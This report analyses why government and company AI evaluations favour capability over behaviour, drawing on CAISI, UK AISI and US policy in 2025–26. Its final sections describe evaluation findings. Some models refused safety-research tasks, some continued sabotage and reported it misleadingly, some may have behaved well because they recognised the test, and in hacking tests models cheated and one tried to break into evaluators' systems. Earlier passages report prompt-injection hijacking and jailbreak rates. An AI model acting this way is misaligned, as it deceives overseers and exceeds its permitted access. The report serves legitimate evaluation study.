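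### Tests that developers would build anyway

Some safety researchers also attribute the tilt toward capability testing to its usefulness in building models. A developer needs a coding test to know whether a change in training has made its model better at coding, whether or not it publishes the score. It can also reuse the software that testers write to draw out a model's abilities, such as software that helps the model use tools or keep track of a long task. Developers would therefore build many capability tests anyway, so a charity that pays for another one may add little and may even speed up the development of more capable models.

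Behaviour tests can reveal problems that could make the product less popular if fixed, such as a model agreeing with users who are plainly wrong or keeping them talking for longer than is good for them. Other tendencies, such as seeking power, may matter a great deal in future models but have almost no effect on sales today. The researchers who make this argument conclude that people outside the companies should concentrate on behaviour. For example, a public ranking of models by how much they flatter users would give every developer a reason to avoid coming last.

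This would explain why evaluation leans toward capability even if no one hides results. It would also make part of that lean harder to call a bias, because a developer may run a coding test to find and fix weaknesses rather than to advertise a high score.

But independent capability testing can still be worth funding, for two reasons. First, a developer can keep its test results private, which doesn't help a government trying to predict what models will be able to do next year. Second, its tests may be poor. A hard, reliable benchmark is expensive to make, and much of its value goes to rivals and the public, so each company has a reason to spend too little on it.

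The same logic applies to some behaviour. An agent that fakes its test results produces software that doesn't work, so a developer has to measure cheating to sell a useful coding agent. The many propensity tests in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card suggest that companies build some behaviour tests without outside pressure. They are least likely to build tests for tendencies that harm someone other than the customer, or that the customer enjoys.

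### When a dangerous ability is costly

Dangerous capability results can be good advertising, but Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests that they can also be a risk to developers. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, and it has safeguards that limit its use for such work. Anthropic promoted the model's ability to find these flaws, and the results it highlighted at the launch included a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench.

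On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models, its most advanced, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic then disabled them for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic described as a narrow problem. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the restrictions after 18 days, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* dates the return of customer access to 1 July.

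The model's ability to find security flaws was clearly part of the cause, because nobody would have worried about the loophole otherwise. It is less clear that publishing a test result hurt Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says that another company had apparently told the government about the loophole, so a quieter launch might not have prevented the order. It also notes that the order raised questions about Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department, although allies of the administration deny a connection. By then, the release of Mythos had helped prompt an executive order on voluntary government testing, which also affects other developers.

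When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November, it gave cybersecurity its own section among the model's strengths. The company apparently hadn't concluded that hacking skill was bad for business. If it had expected these results to do more commercial harm than good, it would probably have moved them to the system card.

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, after which it could no longer block a dangerous user or add a filter, so it had more reason than most developers to remove the ability itself.

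The sacrifice was real but limited, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than the model it replaced, which had scored 33%. The figures also work well as publicity, because customers learn that Moonshot can build a model that scores 90.5% and was responsible enough not to release it. The decision may still have been sincere, but a developer can earn credit both for a dangerous ability and for restraining it.

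### Flattering results or capability results?

Developers can advertise good behaviour as well as restraint. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of its 56 benchmarks developers used in 11 recent releases. Eight releases used versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Three used BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. These were GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. xAI used a test of flattery for Grok 4.1. OpenAI and Anthropic also included safety sections in their November announcements. Developers can quote outside rankings too, as OpenAI could with the low cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra.

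The 2025 announcements offer rough evidence that capability scores appeal to developers more than other favourable results do. Some developer always has the least biased model, or the one least inclined to flatter users. If all favourable results were equally useful, that company would announce its score, just as the leader in maths does. Yet Baack and colleagues found no bias benchmark in a year of announcements from 11 developers. OpenAI had a BBQ result for GPT-5 that year and evidently put it somewhere less prominent. That result may have been disappointing, but it is unlikely that every developer was disappointed by every test of this kind.

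Capability seems to have a commercial advantage of its own, at least in 2025, partly because customers pay for what a model can do for them and partly because good behaviour is awkward to advertise. A customer who hadn't thought about cheating would learn from "Cheats on only 0.8% of tasks" that the product cheats. And where people disagree about the right amount of a trait, such as caution, a higher score may put some customers off.

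This advantage is probably shrinking for some kinds of behaviour. When a chatbot only answered questions, a customer could ignore most of its tendencies. A company that lets an agent change its software or delete its files is harmed by the agent's bad tendencies, so it has reason to prefer a model with fewer of them. The safety sections in the November announcements may be an early response to such customers. The pressure is much weaker when the harm falls on somebody else. A customer who gets good code at a low price loses nothing when the developer doesn't report the electricity used in training or the wages of the people who labelled the data.

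## Capability scores in the contest between the United States and China

Governments don't sell AI models, so for them premise 2 is that capability results are politically useful because they show which country is ahead. CAISI's work is the best evidence for checking this, because it published six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows most fully how a government turns test results into a national ranking.

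### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI (2026) tested the model in April and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains and concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but was about eight months behind the best American models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that V4 and two of the American models in the comparison solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
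|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
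| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| All five | Combined score, in points | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI built five of these benchmarks. It based the three maths tests on questions from existing competitions. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and V4's score on it is an estimate from a sample of them. In the fifth, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI keeps these tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

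### From test answers to months

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, where some questions are harder than others and the examiner wants to estimate each student's ability. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. This is the standard model of capability, with the S-shaped curve $\sigma$ equally steep for every task. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

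This equation has a convenient property. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the comparison:

$$\frac{\text{odds for model 1}}{\text{odds for model 2}} = e^{\theta_1 - \theta_2}.$$

So a given gap in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, however hard the task is. CAISI converts ability into points, and every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are $3^{460/200} = 3^{2.3}$, or about 12.5, times as high.

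On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should succeed $12.5/13.5$ of the time, or about 93%. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58% of the time. If V4 already solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 can only improve on that by about 9 percentage points. Each model's score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true multiple of the odds could easily be anywhere from 10 to 16. The multiple also depends slightly on rounding, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 400 points as a tenfold increase in the odds, which would put GPT-5.5's advantage at about 14 times.

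CAISI converts the gap from points to months by finding the American model that V4 matches. That model is GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If GPT-5 scores about 800, American models gained 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. The lag therefore depends on both the size of the gap and the speed of American progress. If American models had taken 16 months to gain those 460 points, V4 would have been 16 months behind with the same test results.

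Expressing the gap in months makes it politically useful, because a senator can say in a speech that China is eight months behind without knowing anything about item response theory.

### Eight months or two?

DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's scores partly support this. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, and was one point behind on a fifth. Opus 4.6 was far ahead on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which DeepSeek's report did not include.

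Companies often choose which benchmarks to publish. Unlike most of them, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well. It also published its scoring method and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. One of CAISI's findings did little for American prestige. V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar performance and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared their costs.

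Committing to benchmarks in advance prevents one kind of bias, but evaluators still have to choose and weight them. CAISI gave its five domains equal weight, so the one hacking benchmark and the one abstract reasoning benchmark each counted as much as the three maths benchmarks together. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 most in hacking and abstract reasoning. Giving each benchmark equal weight would have raised the share of maths from a fifth to a third, and would probably have shortened the lag. Neither weighting is obviously right, though a government worried about cyberattacks has good reason to care more about hacking than about school maths competitions.

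The single ability score also hides how much V4's performance varies by subject. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 should have made almost no mistakes on a maths test where V4 scored 96%, but GPT-5.5 also scored 96%. A few faulty or exceptionally hard questions could explain that result. Still, V4 was close to the leading models in mathematics and well behind them in hacking, and the "eight months" estimate averages over that difference.

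Another government's evaluation, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covered only hacking and produced different results. On short tasks, V4 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best American models at hacking. Estimates of V4's lag were therefore two, five, more than seven or eight months, depending on which tests were used and who chose them.

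### Why there is no such figure for honesty

A lag in months makes sense only if people agree that a higher score is better and if scores rise steadily, so that each level corresponds to a date. Capability scores largely meet both conditions, but propensity scores often don't. When AISI measured cheating, the rates did not clearly rise or fall with capability. If a Chinese model cheated in 8% of runs, American models might never have had that rate, or might have had it at several different times.

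A statistician could fit CAISI's equation to cheating tests by treating each situation as an exam question, with stronger temptations counting as easier questions. Each model would then get a score for its tendency to cheat. But converting a gap between models' scores into months requires dividing it by the monthly rate of change in scores. The result would be enormous if that rate were close to zero, and meaningless if the rate kept changing sign.

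CAISI had trouble reducing even one narrow tendency to a single number. In late 2025 it measured how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and found about 26% agreement in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The figure that best describes the model depends on the language its users speak. CAISI had also added questions to the test, so the scores weren't directly comparable with those it had published less than three months earlier.

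Harm to society is even harder to rank, because it depends on how many people use a model and what they use it for. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. A rarely used model with strong political bias could do less harm than a popular one with slight bias. To compare their harm, an evaluator would need to study users in many countries, and both models would probably be obsolete before the study was finished.

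Officials who want a ranking get one from capability tests within weeks, while the other two kinds of evaluation rarely produce one. Capability tests would therefore have an advantage in public comparisons between countries even if no official wanted to hide anything.

### When bad behaviour is a welcome finding

The US government has publicised propensity findings too, when they concerned a rival's models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Besides capability, it tested how easily attackers could hijack an agent, whether the models refused malicious requests, and whether they repeated the Chinese government's political narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results among its main findings:

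- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
- With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did.

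Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, welcomed the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes another reaction saying that CAISI had confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models are easy to subvert.

These findings matter to businesses that might use DeepSeek, especially the one on hijacking. The political finding is smaller in absolute terms. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. The test was also one-sided, since the findings CAISI announced include no matching test of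 whether any model repeats misleading claims by the US government.

American companies can gain from such findings as well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested a model from Zhipu, which is called Z.ai outside China. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The warning about Zhipu's model may be entirely justified, but Anthropic sells Claude and can benefit commercially from the comparison.

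Premise 3, that governments lose from propensity findings, therefore does not always hold. A government has little to fear from evidence that a foreign competitor's model is easy to hijack or politically biased. It has an incentive to publish whatever makes its own side look good, and propensity tests can do that as well as capability tests can. But a hacking score may attract more attention than a propensity finding. When the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. AsiaOne's headline, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), mentions only the cyberattacks.

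### The June pause and Senator Budd's letter

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government implemented the president's new executive order on AI. The officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, were increasingly worried that models such as Claude Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results with other agencies. Neither the White House nor CAISI immediately answered Gizmodo's questions.

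Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and American companies that build models and benchmarks. He also praised CAISI for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones, and for revealing weaknesses in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". He cited two CAISI evaluations, the DeepSeek reports of September 2025 and May 2026. The full headline of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), includes the aim to "Maintain America's Competitive Edge".

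Budd's letter is direct evidence for premise 2, since in it a politician asks for more published evaluations partly because they show how Chinese models compare. But it is only one letter, and he may have chosen the arguments most likely to persuade this administration. The pause is evidence against the premise, because officials who cared only about the prestige of American AI would have had little reason to stop a series of reports in which Chinese models trailed.

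### What CAISI published afterwards

CAISI resumed publishing model assessments less than six weeks after the Journal's story. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. The letter may have helped, but the pause was supposed to be temporary. CAISI then published an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July and one of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 17 September. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's publications included no other model assessments since the pause, and so none of an American model. The list does include an earlier one, a joint pre-deployment test with the UK's institute from when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute.

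The new assessments do include American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report compares that model with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Mythos was one of the models that had worried the officials behind the pause, but by July they evidently didn't consider its hacking score too sensitive to publish.

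The new assessments were not uniformly favorable to the United States either. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The six-month gap in overall ability isn't strictly comparable with the eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4, because CAISI had changed its tests in between, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench.

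The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a narrower range of subjects. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a cyberattack test, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

Governments have sound reasons to study open-weight models closely, whichever country is ahead. Developers lose control of these models once they release them. As UK AISI points out, defenders can therefore use the lag between open-weight and closed models to estimate how long they have to fix their systems before attackers can get today's best hacking abilities without restrictions. AISI put that lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

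CAISI may also provide more new information by testing Chinese models than American ones. Zhipu published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish long system cards. CAISI also doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model, and it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers after downloading it. To measure the American models' full hacking ability, it had to use versions with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' cooperation. A developer can require confidentiality in return for such access.

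These reasons explain why CAISI assesses Chinese models, but they don't explain as well why it has published nothing centred on an American one. AISI also depends on access from developers, yet it has published hacking results for GPT-6 Astra and cheating rates for several leading models. American businesses would benefit from an independent report on how often the American agents they use cheat or follow a hijacker's instructions. National pride and confidentiality agreements are both possible reasons why CAISI hasn't published one, and outsiders have had little chance to find out which matters more. The White House finalised its framework for voluntary tests of leading models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it had still not released the text in September.

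## National-security mandates and what they leave out

Government evaluators have limited freedom to choose what they test, because an executive order or a minister's instruction lists the risks they must address. The agency then hires people who understand those risks and asks developers for the access it needs to test for them. New instructions can also change an agency's agreements with the companies it tests. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the directives of its successor, CAISI.

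Premise 2 includes the claim that capability results suit the mandates of security agencies. The table compares five mandates from the two countries.

| Mandate | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | Safety, security and testing of AI models, including alignment with human values | No subject by name |
| CAISSI, 2026 | Capabilities that threaten national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones; rivals' models, including hidden malicious behaviour | Societal impact, and most behaviour of American models |
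| US executive order, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Everything else |
| UK, 2023 | Risks from bias and misinformation up to the most extreme | No subject by name |
| UK, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, and risks from the models themselves | Bias and freedom of speech |

### From safety to "demonstrable risks"

The US AI Safety Institute began as part of a broad programme. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered civil rights and workers as well as security. Within days the Commerce Department announced the institute, which was to develop standards for testing models and help researchers study emerging risks and known impacts. Security was already prominent, since the order called for benchmarks of harmful capabilities, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. President Trump rescinded the order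 in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift since then from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other subjects, but "demonstrable" favours capabilities over tendencies. A tester can show that a model is able to break into a server by having it do so once, but showing that it tends to do so takes many attempts under conditions that the model can't tell from ordinary use.

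The mandate mentions behaviour only in connection with rivals. It directs CAISI to examine adversaries' systems for foreign influence, backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) and "other covert, malicious behavior". It sets no matching task for American systems, although CAISI also writes general guidelines on AI security. Similarly, CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models but none centred on an American one. It is also meant to help the American companies whose models it tests, since its duties include opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

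Even so, the centre has studied cheating by American models because it can inflate their hacking scores. An agency with a narrow mandate can therefore have reason to study a model's behaviour if that behaviour makes its capability tests unreliable.

*US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) will evaluate new models under CAISI's supervision. TRAINS draws on the departments of defence, energy, homeland security and commerce, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency. It hasn't disclosed its benchmarks. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS, but it has published so few that outsiders can't tell how many examined behaviour.

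### A threshold for hacking ability

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is much narrower than CAISI's mandate. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

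The developer of a covered model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with the government to select those partners, who could use their early access to strengthen their defences. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

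As the order describes the benchmark, findings about a model's behaviour cannot affect whether the model is covered. A model that is very good at hacking could cross the threshold even if it always obeys its instructions, and a weaker one would not cross it even if it regularly deceives its users. This is reasonable for the order's immediate purpose, because an electricity company that has to fix its software before criminals get a better hacking tool needs to know how good the tool is. But the threshold would be a poor guide to whether the company could safely let the same model work on its own systems.

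Critics have focused on the secrecy of the process. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects in Breaking Defense (2026) that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't opt out of the NSA's label, which rests on a benchmark the company can't see or contest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA's director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, and proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These assessors might catch errors in the benchmark, but they would still be checking a test of hacking ability.

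### The tests finalised in August

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the order's deadline. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, describes tests of the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing. Nobody had intended the models to attack those companies, so the incidents raised questions about propensity as well as skill. The government had already committed in June to measuring hacking ability, and nothing it has released suggests that it added a test of whether a model stays within the limits of its task.

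Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it leaves out open models and covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Nolan (2026) adds in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible.

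These arrangements would suit some propensity tests well. Measuring how often a model cheats requires the version that customers will use, because changes late in training can alter its behaviour. Thirty days would also allow many runs. The government would therefore have the access it needs to study behaviour, even though the order directs it to focus on other things.

The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the government wasn't obliged to broadcast unclassified material to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director didn't name the companies taking part.

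The campaign group Protect Democracy sued in September for the text of the Trump administration's AI testing framework, its legal basis and the list of companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

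Secrecy makes the tilt toward capability testing harder to estimate. Classified tests of AI models' hacking ability increase capability testing's share of the government's testing effort, and probably its weight in decisions, but a count of published results would miss them.

### Britain drops bias from its institute's remit

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the UK's AI Safety Institute would explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

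Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to UK Parliament, he said the team had always focused on security. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier remit, which also covered wider societal impacts, as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* points out. Perhaps the institute had never done much work on bias, in which case Kyle was mainly withdrawing a promise, not ending a programme.

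Kyle (2025) gave his reasons for the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such an institute, but he cited no evidence of those expectations. He also wrote that his department was dealing with bias and freedom of speech elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which covers ways of checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

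The Fairness Innovation Challenge is a grant competition whose winning projects dealt with bias in fields such as recruitment and health care. The assurance work helps organisations find and use methods for checking AI systems. Kyle didn't claim that either initiative tests the leading models, and neither appears to have AISI's access to models before release. His answer therefore covers bias in some British uses of AI but apparently leaves no part of government measuring it in the leading models.

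Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. He told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the explicit removal of bias from that institute's remit. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a fuller statement, in which he accepts that governments have to address national security risks but says they also need to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment.

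Birtwistle also mentioned scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. If he meant the best-known ones, they involved systems that public bodies used for particular decisions, and testing a general-purpose chatbot wouldn't have prevented them. To that extent, Kyle had a case for studying bias where people use AI. But many organisations now build on the same few models. If one of those models treats people differently according to their names, the bias could affect thousands of products, and testing the model once would take less work than discovering the problem in each product.

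The timing suggests politics played some part. The press release promoted the change as a way to "unleash growth", and in the same week the UK had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international AI agreement in Paris. Neither fact explains why Kyle dropped bias in particular.

### Why capability suits a security agency

Security agencies usually start by asking who might attack. When they test capabilities, they can name a likely attacker, such as a criminal gang that wants to break into a bank or a terrorist who wants to make a toxin, and then test how much the model would help. The June order follows this pattern. Besides creating the benchmark, it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But there may be no attacker to name when an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, and there is often none when people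 are harmed by bias.

Agencies also need rules for when officials should act. If officials agree that more hacking skill means more danger, they can set a threshold and give early warning of every model above it. A threshold for cheating would be harder to set. A model might cheat on 1% of ordinary tasks and half of the impossible ones, so its score would depend on the mix of tasks in the test. For bias, officials would first have to agree on what counts as fair treatment, a political dispute that a security agency would sensibly want to avoid.

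Classified expertise gives these agencies an advantage in testing dangerous capabilities. An NSA specialist may know which attacks work against real networks, and a government weapons scientist can judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would succeed. A university or charity couldn't easily replace these specialists. Secrecy is also justified for such tests, since a published list of successful attacks could help criminals. But staff with security clearances have no special knowledge of how a recruitment tool treats older applicants, and studies of that kind are often useful mainly because their results are published.

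These are considered reasons for a security agency to concentrate on capability, but they don't justify a whole government doing so. Other agencies need to cover what the security agency leaves out. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of advanced AI under civilian control, made the related argument to Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency where people can see and question it.

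Security agencies also have reasons to study AI behaviour, because they use AI as well as defend against it. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. The Congressional Research Service quotes its requirement that the systems agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Hacking scores can't show whether a system meets that requirement. An army that gives an agent access to its networks, for example, needs to know whether the agent will follow orders.

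### Would a model sabotage safety research?

A security mandate can allow propensity testing. Since taking on such a mandate in February 2025, AISI has published some of the most detailed propensity studies by any government body. Several test whether a model working inside an AI company would secretly undermine research meant to make later models safer.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested four leading models on safety research tasks, casting them as coding assistants at an AI company. The tests varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, how much freedom the model had and whether the work threatened to replace it. They found no confirmed sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help, citing concerns such as the direction of the research or being involved in their own training. A refusal is less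 worrying than secret sabotage because the user can see it, but frequent refusals could still slow safety research.

UK AISI then expanded the test to 297 scenarios. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each model worked through a whole task alone, and a language model and human reviewers checked the transcripts. None of the four sabotaged the research unprompted, and the two newest models almost never refused to help.

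Finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real work, which they weren't, and the model had attempted each once, the true rate of sabotage could be as high as about 1%, which would alarm a company running thousands of agents. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked to, so AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

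In a second test, AISI used another model to write realistic records of an agent starting to sabotage its work, cut the records off at various points and had the tested model continue from there. This could happen in practice if one agent took over an unfinished task from another. The tested model could expose and repair the damage or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

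The researchers also compared the models' private reasoning with what they told the user. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model presented its work misleadingly in 65% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 65% figure covers only a small part of the tests, and AISI doesn't know what caused the difference. A pure capability test would miss it, because all four models could presumably write both honest and misleading reports.

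### Cheating on the hacking tests

AISI's study of cheating, published in July 2026, grew out of its hacking tests. All five models that AISI names tried to cheat at times: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Their methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

In one case, AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task. The model kept trying to get around the problem, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI thinks it might have worked against less secure systems.

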